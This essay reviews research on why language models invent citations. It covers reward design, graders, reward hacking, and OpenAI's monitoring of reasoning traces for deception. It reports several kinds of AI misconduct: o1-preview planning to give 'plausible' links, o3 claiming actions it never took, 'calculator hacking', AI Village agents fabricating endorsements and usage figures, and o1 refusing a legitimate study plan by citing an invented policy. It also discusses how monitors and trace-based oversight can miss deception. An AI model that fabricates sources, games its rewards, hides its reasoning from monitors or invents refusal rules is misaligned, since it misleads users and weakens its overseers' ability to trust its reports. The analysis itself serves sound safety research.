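The judges in these studies were lenient mainly towards faults that can only be found by looking up the source. They marked answers down for nonsensical titles, odd years and unnecessary references, but hardly at all for swapped links, and fake sources often led them to choose a false answer. An invented paper with a sensible title and a plausible year should therefore be among the hardest faults for them to catch. It may be even harder to catch in a reading list. The judges in Yin and colleagues' test could use what they knew about phones or vaccines to reject a false claim, but a list of papers on bridge cables makes no claims beyond the references themselves.

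The graders at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google may not be equally lenient. Most of the models tested were general models prompted to act as judges. Skywork was the only one trained as a reward model, and unlike the others, it didn't favor long answers and strongly penalized extra citations. A developer's private reward model could differ just as much, whether it was more lenient or stricter.

Public training data gives some reason to expect graders to be lenient about invented references. Hou and colleagues searched for preference datasets that contained citations, several answers to each question and clear human votes, and found only SciArena and ResearchQA. Many datasets they expected to contain citations had none. Training on data like this would give a reward model few examples of a person rejecting an answer because its sources were invented. Developers may have much better unreleased data.

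Developers also have simple ways to make a grader stricter. Yin and colleagues improved all three of their judges by adding a few sentences to the prompt, and a grader with web access could search for each title. Even with search, judges can disagree over whether a real source supports a claim. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a majority vote among several judges does not fix this, because there is no verified answer to check the vote against. But checking whether a paper exists is much easier, and a developer could catch most invented references by giving its grader a database of papers.

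Any developer could measure how lenient its grader is by taking a set of good answers, replacing some of the real references with well-formed invented ones, and recording how far the scores fall. This would give the catch rate and the penalty needed for the break-even calculation.

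## Does changing the reward change how often models invent sources?

Changing the reward can cut a model's rate of false answers by more than half, but the experiments that showed this used factual questions rather than requests for references. Only one experiment appears to have rewarded a model for citing works that exist, and it reduced fabrication much less.

### Rewarding references that exist

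That experiment is a student's course project at Stanford from 2026. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, used RL to train Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with references from memory. A program looked up each reference in two scholarly databases, Crossref and OpenAlex, and counted it as valid if the details matched a record closely enough. Each answer then scored

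R = (valid − 2 × invalid)/N − 0.1 × k/|S|

where N is the number of references, |S| is the number of sentences and k is the number of sentences without a citation. An answer with no references scored −1. The checker seems fairly reliable, since in a test on 47 references it accepted no invalid ones and rejected about 8% of the valid ones.

Goyal trained the model on questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each. After 750 training steps, the share of references that failed the check had fallen from 85.5% to 76.7%, and scores had improved on 30 of the 40 questions. With more training, the share rose to 79.7% by step 1,479, though that rise is small enough to be chance. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, also did best at step 750.

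In raw counts, valid references rose from 168 to 287 across the 160 answers, while invalid ones fell only from about 990 to 945. The model mostly added real references and kept inventing others at nearly the same rate per answer. An untrained Llama 3.1 70B had a failure rate of 68.5%, lower than that of the trained 8B model, as we would expect if the failures came from memory errors.

Even the drop of 8.8 percentage points may overstate the improvement. Goyal ran the training with a single random seed and picked the best checkpoint by its results on the same 40 questions. The model also learned to leave out DOIs, which appeared in 54% of its references before training and 14% afterwards. The checker rejected a reference if its DOI led to a different paper, apparently even when the title and authors were right, so dropping the DOI could turn a failure into a pass without changing the work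 cited. In Goyal's example about irritable bowel syndrome, four of the original model's six rejected references failed because of their DOIs.

Goyal looked for reward hacking and found no recycled references or stuffed citations. Part of the evidence is that answers with positive scores cited an average of 7.5 references after training, up from 2.5 before. But only 1.9% of answers scored above zero before training and 2.5% afterwards, so these averages are based on three answers before training and four after.

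The trained model's citations became less relevant on some questions. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, it had previously cited a study on that subject, but after training it cited better-known papers on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The reward had no term for relevance, and famous papers are easier to recall.

### Citing nothing would have scored higher

Leave aside the small penalty for uncited sentences, and let v be the share of an answer's references that are valid. The score is then

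v − 2(1 − v) = 3v − 2

This gives −1.57 for the original model (v = 0.145) and −1.30 for the trained one (v = 0.233), almost exactly the averages that Goyal measured. An answer with no references gets −1, so citing references scores higher than citing none only when more than a third of them are valid, and neither model came close to that share. The original model could have gained 0.56 points by dropping all its references, more than twice the 0.26 it gained from training. Training instead raised its references per answer from 7.2 to 7.7.

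Goyal set the score of −1 to stop the model from avoiding penalties by citing nothing. The score would work for a model with a good memory, but it gave this one an incentive to cite nothing.

The model probably missed this incentive because it almost never wrote an answer without references. The algorithm compared four answers to each question, and RL cannot reinforce a behaviour that appears in none of them. If one answer in a thousand had no references, only about three of the first 750 groups of four would have included one. The algorithm also limits how far the model can move from its original behaviour at each step.

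The grader looked up every reference and deducted twice as much for an invalid one as it awarded for a valid one. The trained model still gives nearly eight references per answer, and about three-quarters of them fail a lookup, so it would score higher by giving none. Someone who saw only the model's answers would naturally guess that the grader counted references without checking them. Persistent fabrication is therefore weak evidence that the reward favoured fabrication.

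### How similar rewards lead to different behaviour

Controlled experiments on other tasks support the same caution. In one task from *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), a model judges whether a Python function is correct. The verdict "correct" always earns b points, because no test can prove a function correct. The verdict "buggy" earns r points, but only if the model supplies an input on which the function fails. A model can therefore call a buggy function correct and be sure of b points. If its counterexamples work with probability p, reporting the bug earns more points on average when pr is greater than b.

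Most of the runs used logic puzzles with the same structure. Bottman and Oblomkov compared a checker, which rewarded an honest verdict only if its supporting work was valid, with a lottery, which rewarded one at random with probability p, regardless of the work. Both gave the same average reward at the start. They set pr/b to 0.95, which slightly favoured bluffing. In all four runs with the checker, honesty dipped and then recovered, ending at 68–85%, while all four lottery runs collapsed into bluffing. Under the checker, the model's work improved until honesty had the higher expected reward, whereas the lottery gave no extra reward for better work.

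The order of training mattered too. On harder puzzles with the ratio at 0.92, a model trained on that reward from the start fell to 4–15% honesty and was at most 47% honest after 160 steps. When the model first trained under a more generous reward, it stayed at least 67% honest after the ratio dropped to 0.92. Anyone inferring a reward from behaviour would therefore need to know the model's starting ability and earlier training.

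On some of the puzzles, a probe fitted before RL could still read the true answer after the model had collapsed into bluffing. Training had changed what the model reported without erasing the information. The same could happen with references, but nobody has run this test on them.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly testing how rewarding guesses affects a model. The researchers trained the same models with the same algorithm and changed only the scores. One reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other differed only in giving 0 for "I don't know". The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B without documents to consult, averaged over four sets of factual questions.

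| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Abstention scores −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Abstention scores 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Changing the score for abstaining by one point cut wrong answers by two-thirds. The first reward eliminated abstention, as we would expect from Kalai and colleagues' exam analogy. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar, with 70.6% of answers wrong under the first reward and 12.9% under the second. However, Qwen's correct answers also fell under the second reward, from 22.7% before training to 18.6%.

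Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining, a, while letting Llama consult retrieved documents. If a wrong answer scores −1 and the grader catches every error, then by the earlier break-even rule, answering scores higher on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2.

| Abstention scores | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
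| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Each increase in the score for abstaining led to more abstention and fewer wrong answers, as the rule predicts. This is good causal evidence that the reward affects guessing. The last increase also lowered the share of correct answers by six points, so more credit for abstention isn't always better.

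However, scoring abstention as an error does not always increase wrong answers. When Llama had retrieved documents to use, that reward reduced its average rate of wrong answers from 54.1% to 47.7%, because the model learned to find more correct answers. The incentive to guess does the most harm when a model has no way to find out the answer, as when it writes references from memory.

Training with rewards also worked better than training on examples. After Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to say "I don't know" to questions it could not answer, it abstained on 91% of a set of grade-school maths problems, even though the original model had solved 83% of the set. The version trained with a neutral reward for abstention declined fewer than 3% of the problems.

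The grader had a known answer for each of these questions. A grader of open-ended reading lists has no answer key and would need to look up each title, so the size of the effect may be different for references.

### Checking longer answers against documents

Longer answers can mix true and false statements, which makes the reward harder to design. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared three rewards for Qwen3-8B. The first was an LLM judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. The second was VeriScore, an automatic method that splits an answer into claims and measures how many are supported by web documents. The third was a binary reward that gave 1 point if the answer contradicted none of the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise.

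| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 60.6% |
| Quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| No contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% |

The judge's row is the most relevant to the theory that graders reward whatever looks right. This judge had no documents, and in one example it raised its rating by only 0.1 when Chen, Asai and colleagues corrected a factual error. Training against it increased false claims in long answers by just 3.5 points, and short answers improved a little. A grader that does not check facts may leave existing errors in place more than it creates new ones.

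After training with the binary reward, the average number of claims in the model's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). The trained model abstained on 55% of short questions about people and things. When the prompt required it to guess on those questions, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so the reward had evidently changed which questions the model answered without changing how many it could answer correctly.

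This reward might do little to reduce invented references. It checks only for contradictions, and documents are unlikely to mention a paper that doesn't exist. To catch an invented reference, a grader has to mark the answer down when a search for the title finds nothing.

The binary reward could also be exploited. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened the penalty for moving away from the original model, the model started writing very short answers, which contain fewer mistakes but are less useful. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with rewarding factual precision alone. Early in that work, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes gave one sentence about him and then a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Like Goyal's model, which cited famous papers on the wrong subject, it supplied true material that was easier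 to produce than an answer.

Their solution was a reward with three parts:

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × W

Here T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that web evidence supports. W is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weights of detail and quality, respectively. Training with this reward lowered the hallucination rate by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks, and answers contained 23% more supported claims.

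The weights have to be right, because the detail term can outweigh the penalty for mistakes. Suppose one answer makes ten claims, all supported, and another makes 50, ten of them unsupported. The first term is 0.91 for the short answer and 0.78 for the long one, but the long answer earns 1.32λ more for detail. If the judge scores both equally, the long answer wins when λ is above about 0.095. A reward meant to discourage false claims can therefore favour the answer with more of them. The same could happen with references if a developer rewarded long lists too generously.

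*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) proposes a citation reward for agents that search the web. An LLM judge checks the agent's answer against criteria for factual grounding and how well the evidence connects, and the agent gets a bonus based on the share of criteria it meets. It gets the bonus only if its final answer is right. This prevents the agent from being rewarded for well-sourced wrong answers, but it also means that a wrong answer with real sources scores no better than one with invented sources.

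Such systems can also improve without retraining. Rao and colleagues nearly eliminated broken links from commercial models by giving them a link-checking tool, without changing any reward.

### When reinforcement learning makes models guess more

Rewards can also increase guessing on tasks that weren't part of the training. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open-weight models on competition maths problems, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They then gave the models three tests made up of questions with no answer, such as problems with a key number missing. Training had cut refusals by more than 80%. Three of the models refused at most 9% of the questions in each test, even though the prompt told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know.

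Shi and colleagues restored most of the refusals by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding "I don't know" on those. The three larger models then refused 70–99% of the unanswerable questions. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely improved on maths. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by five points or less, but it fell by up to ten on one small set of competition problems.

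One of the tests used factual questions such as where all aliens live, so maths training had changed how the models responded outside maths. A developer could presumably make a model less willing to admit that it knows no more papers, even if the training never scored a reference. The remedy is harder to judge. All the answerable questions were in maths, so the tests don't show whether a model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions also refuses many that it could answer.

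Comparisons of released models give less consistent results. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on two sets of factual questions. All four models trained with both fine-tuning on reasoning examples and RL were more accurate than their counterparts on both sets. DeepSeek-R1 answered 28.5% of SimpleQA correctly, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Models trained with RL but without the reasoning examples did worse than their counterparts in five of six comparisons, and in one case accuracy fell from 45.4% to 15.5%.

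A drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model is hallucinating more. Yao and colleagues found that the RL-only models often got stuck repeating themselves or gave a final answer that did not match their reasoning, either of which could lower accuracy without any extra guessing. Accuracy and hallucination can also rise together, as they did when Wei and colleagues scored abstention as an error.

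Chen, Kulikov and colleagues measured long answers and found that DeepSeek-R1's hallucination rate was about 10 points higher than DeepSeek-V3's. Reasoning training therefore appears to reduce or increase hallucination depending on whether the test asks for one fact or many. A reading list is more like a long answer, but neither study measured references, and the models differ in more than their rewards.

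### A disputed result on human feedback

The best-known evidence that training can teach models to mislead their graders is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024). Naboulsi describes it as the closest earlier result to his own. Wen and colleagues tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually relies on a reward model, on questions about long stories and on programming problems. They reported that it made models better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks, although nobody had intended to train them to mislead.

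Other researchers later examined the code and found problems with the experiments on stories. The reward model was not given the story, so it could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. The model in training was given just the opening, which in about 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The critics re-ran one version with a newer Llama model and a prompt to reason before answering, and gave both the reward model and the model in training the full story. Accuracy rose during training to more than 70%, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed around 50%, no better than chance.

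Wen and colleagues replied that the reward model's lack of information was deliberate, because human raters often have no time to read a long source. They also pointed out that they had never rewarded or demonstrated deception. The critics had re-run only one version and had not repeated the tests with human evaluators.

The criticism is a good reason not to treat the result as typical of RLHF. But for references, a grader without the source is the case that matters. The critics tested something close to it when they again removed most of the story but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Training with a grader that lacks the source evidently doesn't improve accuracy, but it doesn't reliably reduce it.

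### How much of the habit comes before any reward

Changing a reward shows what training can do, but not what made existing models invent references. To study that, Naboulsi tested three families of open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. On questions about real but obscure works, an estimated 4.8% of the base models' answers contained a fabricated citation, compared with 56.7% of the final models' answers. Some of this rise occurred because the base models rarely cited anything, with citations in 5–21% of their answers, compared with 76–84% for the final models.

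Most of the increase in fabrication came with supervised fine-tuning, before any grader had scored the models' answers. After that stage, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times the base model's. They rose to 17 times the base model's after training on preferences between pairs of answers, and stayed at that level after RL, the last stage.

The results did not support Naboulsi's prediction that the rise would be steepest for obscure works, where a model is most likely to invent sources. With three more models included, the rise was slightly smaller for obscure works than for better-known ones, although the experiment had limited power to detect a small effect.

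He also built a simple preference model that scored answers only on surface features, such as the number of citations and whether they looked correctly formatted. It scored the final model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs. This fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so almost all of the preference came from the number of citations. Such a grader would favour models that fabricate more. But the judges that Hou and colleagues studied mostly did not reward extra citations, and some penalized them, so real graders may not behave this way.

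Reward may explain part of the increase, since preference training added to it. But the largest part came from training models to copy examples, from which a model can learn that a good answer has citations without learning which papers exist. Developers often use other models to write these examples, so the rewards used to train those models may have had an indirect influence.

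## What do reasoning traces say when a model invents a source?

A few traces contain a remark that the model cannot look up a source and should write something plausible instead. The best-known example is in OpenAI's system card for o1-preview, published in September 2024. After a long conversation about brownie recipes, the user asked for more references. The reasoning trace included a plan to "provide actual or plausible links", followed by "Remember, the model cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones." The answer listed twelve references with links and descriptions. According to OpenAI, none of them existed, and the model did not warn the user that it could not check them.

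OpenAI published only parts of the trace, with a one-line summary in place of a passage about what the references should look like. We therefore can't see whether the model considered any link individually. The published parts don't mention a grader, a score or the chance that anyone would check.

### Counting intentional hallucinations

The example comes from a study in which OpenAI prompted GPT-4o to look for deception in o1-preview's traces and answers. OpenAI defined deception as knowingly giving a user incorrect information, or leaving out something crucial in a way that could create a false belief. GPT-4o read 102,443 responses to synthetic ChatGPT prompts and gave a reason for each one it flagged, and OpenAI sorted the flags by reason. It called false content an "intentional hallucination" if the trace contained some evidence that o1-preview was aware it was false. In December 2024,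 OpenAI reported the same kind of study for the full o1 model.

| | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| All flagged responses | 811 (0.79%) | 180 (0.17%) |
| Intentional hallucinations | 389 (0.38%) | 43 (0.04%) |
| Unintentional hallucinations | 183 (0.18%) | no such category |
| Overconfident answers | 18 (0.02%) | no such category |
| Invented policies | no such category | 91 (0.09%) |
| Other | 221 (0.22%) | 46 (0.04%) |

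The "invented policies" were cases where o1 withheld an answer because of a rule that did not exist. For example, it refused to help a student write a study plan for a Chinese university after deciding this would be cheating. Both system cards report that intentional hallucinations occurred mainly when users asked for articles, websites, books or similar sources that the model could not easily verify without internet search.

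The percentages are shares of all responses, and most of the prompts presumably didn't ask for sources. If 2% of the prompts did, the 389 intentional hallucinations could make up to 19% of the answers to those prompts. OpenAI doesn't report how many prompts asked for sources.

About two-thirds of the hallucinations flagged for o1-preview were intentional, but the share among all its hallucinations may be different. The monitor was meant to detect deception, so it was unlikely to flag an honest mistake. And if o1-preview invented a link without mentioning this in the trace, the monitor had no evidence that the invention was intentional.

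### Why 92% accuracy says little about rare events

OpenAI tested the monitor on a small set of deceptive and non-deceptive responses from o1-preview, and it classified 92% of them correctly. We can infer very little from that figure about the monitor's performance on the full sample. If deception is as rare as the study suggests, a monitor that never flagged anything would be more than 99% accurate.

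The monitor raised 811 flags on the full sample, so it wrongly flagged at most about 0.8% of honest responses. A false-alarm rate of 8% would have produced about 8,200 false alarms, ten times the number of flags it raised. But a rate of 0.8% would be enough to account for all 811 flags.

The share of flags that are correct is

b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of responses that are deceptive, s is the share of those that the monitor catches, and f is the share of honest responses that it wrongly flags. Suppose b is 0.4% and s is 84%. If f is 0.1%, about 77% of the flags are correct, but if f is 0.4%, only 46% are. To tell these cases apart, OpenAI would have needed a validation set with a thousand or more honest responses, because 100 would probably produce no false alarms in either case.

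The monitor could also have missed many cases. If half of the validation set was deceptive and all of the monitor's mistakes were misses, it caught only 84% of the deceptive responses. The true number of intentional hallucinations could therefore be higher or lower than 389, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 389 were checked by hand.

The fall from 389 to 43 is too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear. Other measures of hallucination hardly changed between the two models. The rate stayed at 44% on SimpleQA and fell only from 23% to 20% on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. OpenAI may have improved how o1 handles requests for sources in particular. Or o1 may have invented sources about as often but written fewer remarks that revealed it. Or the monitor, which OpenAI had validated only on responses from o1-preview, may have missed more such remarks.

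One of the o1 examples also shows how much these judgements depend on unpublished text. A user who had been discussing detectors asked for papers, and o1 cited "Souza, D. A. & Santos, R. F. (2018)" on focusing X-rays, with a journal, volume and page numbers. OpenAI could not find the paper in a quick search, and writes that the trace suggests the model knew it could not make up or find references. The published excerpt contains only a plan to provide references on the topics already discussed, so the evidence that the model knew this must be in the part OpenAI left out.

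### Did o1-preview know that the links were fake?

Demski, who publicized the hypothesis that training had rewarded o1 for plausible links, argued that the model knew users wanted valid ones. He asked o1-preview whether people who request references want only valid links or ones that merely look plausible. It replied that they generally expect valid links, and that broken ones could mislead and frustrate them. Demski concluded that the model had at least skipped an obvious check on its answer. He thought it more likely that the model had deliberately tried to deceive the user, despite interpreting the request as one for valid links.

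Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, questioned whether o1 knew it was making references up. Language models memorize a great many web addresses, so a model may recall a page's address even if it cannot open the page. The first brownie link pointed to a supposed recipe on Sally's Baking Addiction, a real site with many brownie recipes. When Gwern asked GPT-4o about the link, it treated the address as real. Gwern also pointed out that "plausible" can mean "reasonable". On that reading, o1 planned to give its best recollection because it could not look anything up.

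Another participant in the discussion replied that the trace contrasts plausible links with actual ones right where it mentions the lack of access. This slightly favours Demski's reading, though the participant accepted that it isn't conclusive.

Gwern's test is good evidence about only one link, and that link was easy because the site exists. All twelve references in OpenAI's example failed. A model with a 20% chance of recalling each address correctly would miss all twelve only about 7% of the time. But OpenAI may have chosen the example because it was so striking, and a model with a poor memory for addresses could get all twelve wrong without recognizing that any were fake.

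Demski's test shows that o1-preview could describe what users want when asked, but not that it used this information when it wrote about brownies. Models often fail to apply what they can state in another conversation, as GPT-4 did with the factors of 9677.

The trace best supports a narrower claim than either side's. The model represented that it could not retrieve the links, and its answer left this out. OpenAI says only that the trace suggests the model knew it could not access URLs. The omission was still misleading, but OpenAI's category requires evidence that the model was aware its answer was wrong, and being unable to check a link is different from knowing that it is fake. Some of the other 388 cases may have the same problem.

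OpenAI was encouraged that the monitor found no case of o1-preview deceiving a user for reasons "other than satisfying the user request". This is some evidence against more worrying motives, at least in the traces that the monitor flagged. Demski found this reassurance unconvincing, because fake links do not satisfy someone who wants references. They could satisfy only a user who never clicks on them or a grader that cannot open links.

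Several participants thought the trace might reflect a missing skill rather than an intention, since o1-preview may never have learned to question a link after writing it. Demski accepted that ordinary models also invent references, but he was surprised that the trace seemed to encourage this in a model that OpenAI had trained to reason its way to correct answers.

Changing the prompt could help to settle the disagreement. *Why did my model do that?* varies the instructions in cases where DeepSeek-R1 and o3 seemed to perform badly on purpose, and concludes that confusion about what the user wanted explained nearly all of this behaviour. A critic strongly disagreed about o3, citing more detailed experiments that also tested whether the model's behaviour depended on the consequences. In the brownie case, a researcher could tell the model that an unchecked link is worse than no link. If the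 model still listed plausible links it hadn't checked, confusion about the request would no longer explain them.

### False sources in later models

OpenAI's later studies use different categories, so their results can't be compared directly with the figures of 0.38% and 0.04%, but they show that models kept misrepresenting where their answers came from. In its system card for o3, OpenAI (2025) reported that the model makes more claims than o1, and therefore more correct and more incorrect ones. On PersonQA, o3 answered 59% of questions correctly and hallucinated on 33%, compared with 47% and 16% for the version of o1 then in use.

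Transluce found that o3 described actions it had not taken, a fault similar to fabricating a citation. A model that claims to have run a program it never ran has invented the source of its answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges the problem and adds that o3 sometimes made up past experiences or claimed to have finished tasks it had not.

The same card describes a test that resembles the brownie case. OpenAI gave models questions that required a tool such as a web browser, then disabled the tool or made it return errors. Judged by their answers, o3 was deceptive in 61% of cases and GPT-5's reasoning version in 11%. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, the rates were 87% for o3 and 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version.

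OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks like these and rewarded it for reporting that it could not complete them. The results are therefore good evidence that such training works on similar tasks, but weaker evidence about requests for references from memory, where the model gets no error message when something goes wrong.

OpenAI also had a monitor read traces from a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. These rates are not comparable with o1's because the definition of deception, the prompts and probably the monitor had changed. On OpenAI's validation set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. The problem of rare events remains, since the 81% depends on how common deception was in that set. If half of the conversations were deceptive, the monitor wrongly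 flagged about 20% of the honest ones. Its rate on real traffic must be lower, because it flagged less than 5% of all responses there.

GPT-5 did worse than o3 in only one category, deciding not to cite sources when its instructions required them. OpenAI notes that there was often nothing relevant to cite. Some of this "deception" may therefore be better than the alternative, because requiring a model to always cite something encourages it to invent sources.

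GPT-5.1 developed a new habit of using its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". OpenAI blames a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool, according to a passage from the company that Jayjader quotes in a forum post. The habit accounted for most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) still tracks it, under the label "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

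Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed old conversations with GPT-5.4 and predicted that the habit would appear at a rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns. The actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. The model did not invent references in these cases, but the episode is unusually clear evidence that a grading mistake can teach a model to give the appearance of research, because the developer itself identified the faulty reward.

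### Inventions without a revealing remark

Observers outside the companies have found many fabrications but few reasoning traces in which a model admits to one. In the AI Village, a long-running project, agents based on different companies' models pursue open-ended goals with their own computers and a group chat. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that the project had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each, and its staff had not noticed any trace in which an agent stated an intention to lie and then did so.

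The agents nevertheless made up a lot of evidence. Four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, and most of the emails contained false statements. The charity Heifer International declined to use a tool the agents had built, but the agents later claimed in emails that the charity had validated the tool and was deploying it worldwide. Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented usage figures and teacher testimonials for a puzzle game. The only explanation in its trace was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance".

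That remark explains what the figures are for, but not whether they are real. OpenAI's monitor would probably not have counted the case as an intentional hallucination, although the model had no data to draw on. In the Heifer case, Claude Opus 4.1's notes contained both the rejection and another agent's claim that the charity had endorsed the tool. Tekofsky compares this to doublethink, because the model seemed to hold two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

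From one trace to the next, a model can also lose track of what it made up. When o3 lacked some piece of data, it often wrote a made-up placeholder into its notes. Tekofsky found that o3 did this far more than the other agents. The project periodically compressed o3's notes, and the fact that the placeholder was made up could get lost. If o3 later presented the placeholder as real, the trace from that moment might contain no sign of the invention, and only an earlier trace would show where the information came from.

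### Asking for a confession

One alternative is to ask the model about its answer afterwards. In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to write a second output that reports whether its answer followed all the instructions. A separate reward model scored this confession only for honesty, and the score did not affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault did not reduce the model's reward.

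One user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its trace that the counts "may not be exact", but it still put "(12)" or "(18)" after the sentences. Like an invented reference, these labels look like evidence that the work was done, in this case counting the words. The model then wrote in its confession that the sentences didn't have the required lengths.

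Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all responses. The share of violations it left unconfessed depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if it did so in half of its responses, and 22% if it did so in a fifth.

According to OpenAI, almost all the misses occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. A confession is therefore unlikely to expose a reference that the model mistakes for a real one. This limitation could help researchers, because an invented reference that the model readily confesses to is harder to explain as a pure memory error. That evidence would be imperfect, since a model may recognize a title as fake only after writing it.

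Confessions also worked when the model answered without a reasoning trace, so researchers could use them on models that don't write one. But OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept, and the model needs extra training to confess this reliably.

### Are traces faithful?

Researchers call a trace **faithful** if it matches the process that produced the answer. Many studies plant a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the trace mentions that the model used it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which traces from three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than those from ordinary models, although the study tested only one type of hint.

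Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful traces without planting anything in the prompts (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025). They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" Each model answered each question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues called a pair unfaithful if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions and if the errors followed a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type.

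The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short limit on its reasoning. The test detects only one strong form of inconsistency, so these low rates don't mean that nearly all traces are faithful. A base version of Llama 3.1 had a higher rate than a related model trained to follow instructions, which suggests the bias isn't purely a product of later training.

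Two of the details are relevant to invented sources. Models often changed the facts to suit the answer, for example by giving the same film different release dates in response to the two questions. And when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was allowed to reason for much longer, it sometimes made up grounds for answering questions it had previously declined for lack of information. More reasoning can therefore give a model more opportunity to find reasons to answer instead of abstaining.

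Arcuschin and colleagues also found that probes could partly detect the bias before the reasoning began. They suggest that the models sometimes settle on an answer early and then construct a justification, though the wording of a question may also affect which facts a model recalls. Sahil had similarly raised the possibility that o1 tended to produce fake links anyway and that training shaped its traces to fit that tendency. If so, the remark about plausible links rationalized the answer but did not cause it.

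A trace can also leave out important parts of a decision. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of a model's behaviour by changing the prompt, and reports cases where nobody could have predicted what the model did from its trace. But in tests on Qwen3-8B, interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, gave no advantage over reading the transcript.

OpenAI's tests give further reasons to keep reading traces. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, monitors with access to the trace detected problems much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. GPT-5.4 also had little ability to control its reasoning on request. When told to avoid certain words or write only in lowercase, for example, it succeeded in 0.3% of traces that were 10,000 characters long. A model this poor at controlling its trace would probably have trouble hiding a plan to invent links.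 These results may not apply to the newer models OpenAI has since released.

A trace is more useful when it contains a revealing remark, such as a plan to write plausible links. Such a plan is evidence that the model represented some doubt, even if the plan did not cause the answer. A trace in which the model presents a fake paper without comment is compatible with all three explanations.

### Graders that saw the traces

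Training can make revealing remarks rarer without making the model more honest. If a grader sees a plan to make up links in the trace and lowers the score, the model could learn to stop inventing links, or to invent them without writing down the plan. OpenAI's policy of keeping traces from graders was meant to prevent the second outcome.

The policy has sometimes failed. In some of the training for recent OpenAI models, graders had access to the traces. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, assesses OpenAI's account of the mistake. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected graders scored 1.5% of the model's attempts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, exposing traces in 8% of training episodes. Redwood Research's earlier post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally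 trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake.

OpenAI concluded that the effect on its models was probably small. Seeing the traces did not measurably change the graders' scores, and a general measure of how much monitors could learn from the traces stayed fairly constant during training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure. The reviewer mostly agreed, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the mistake would otherwise have caused.

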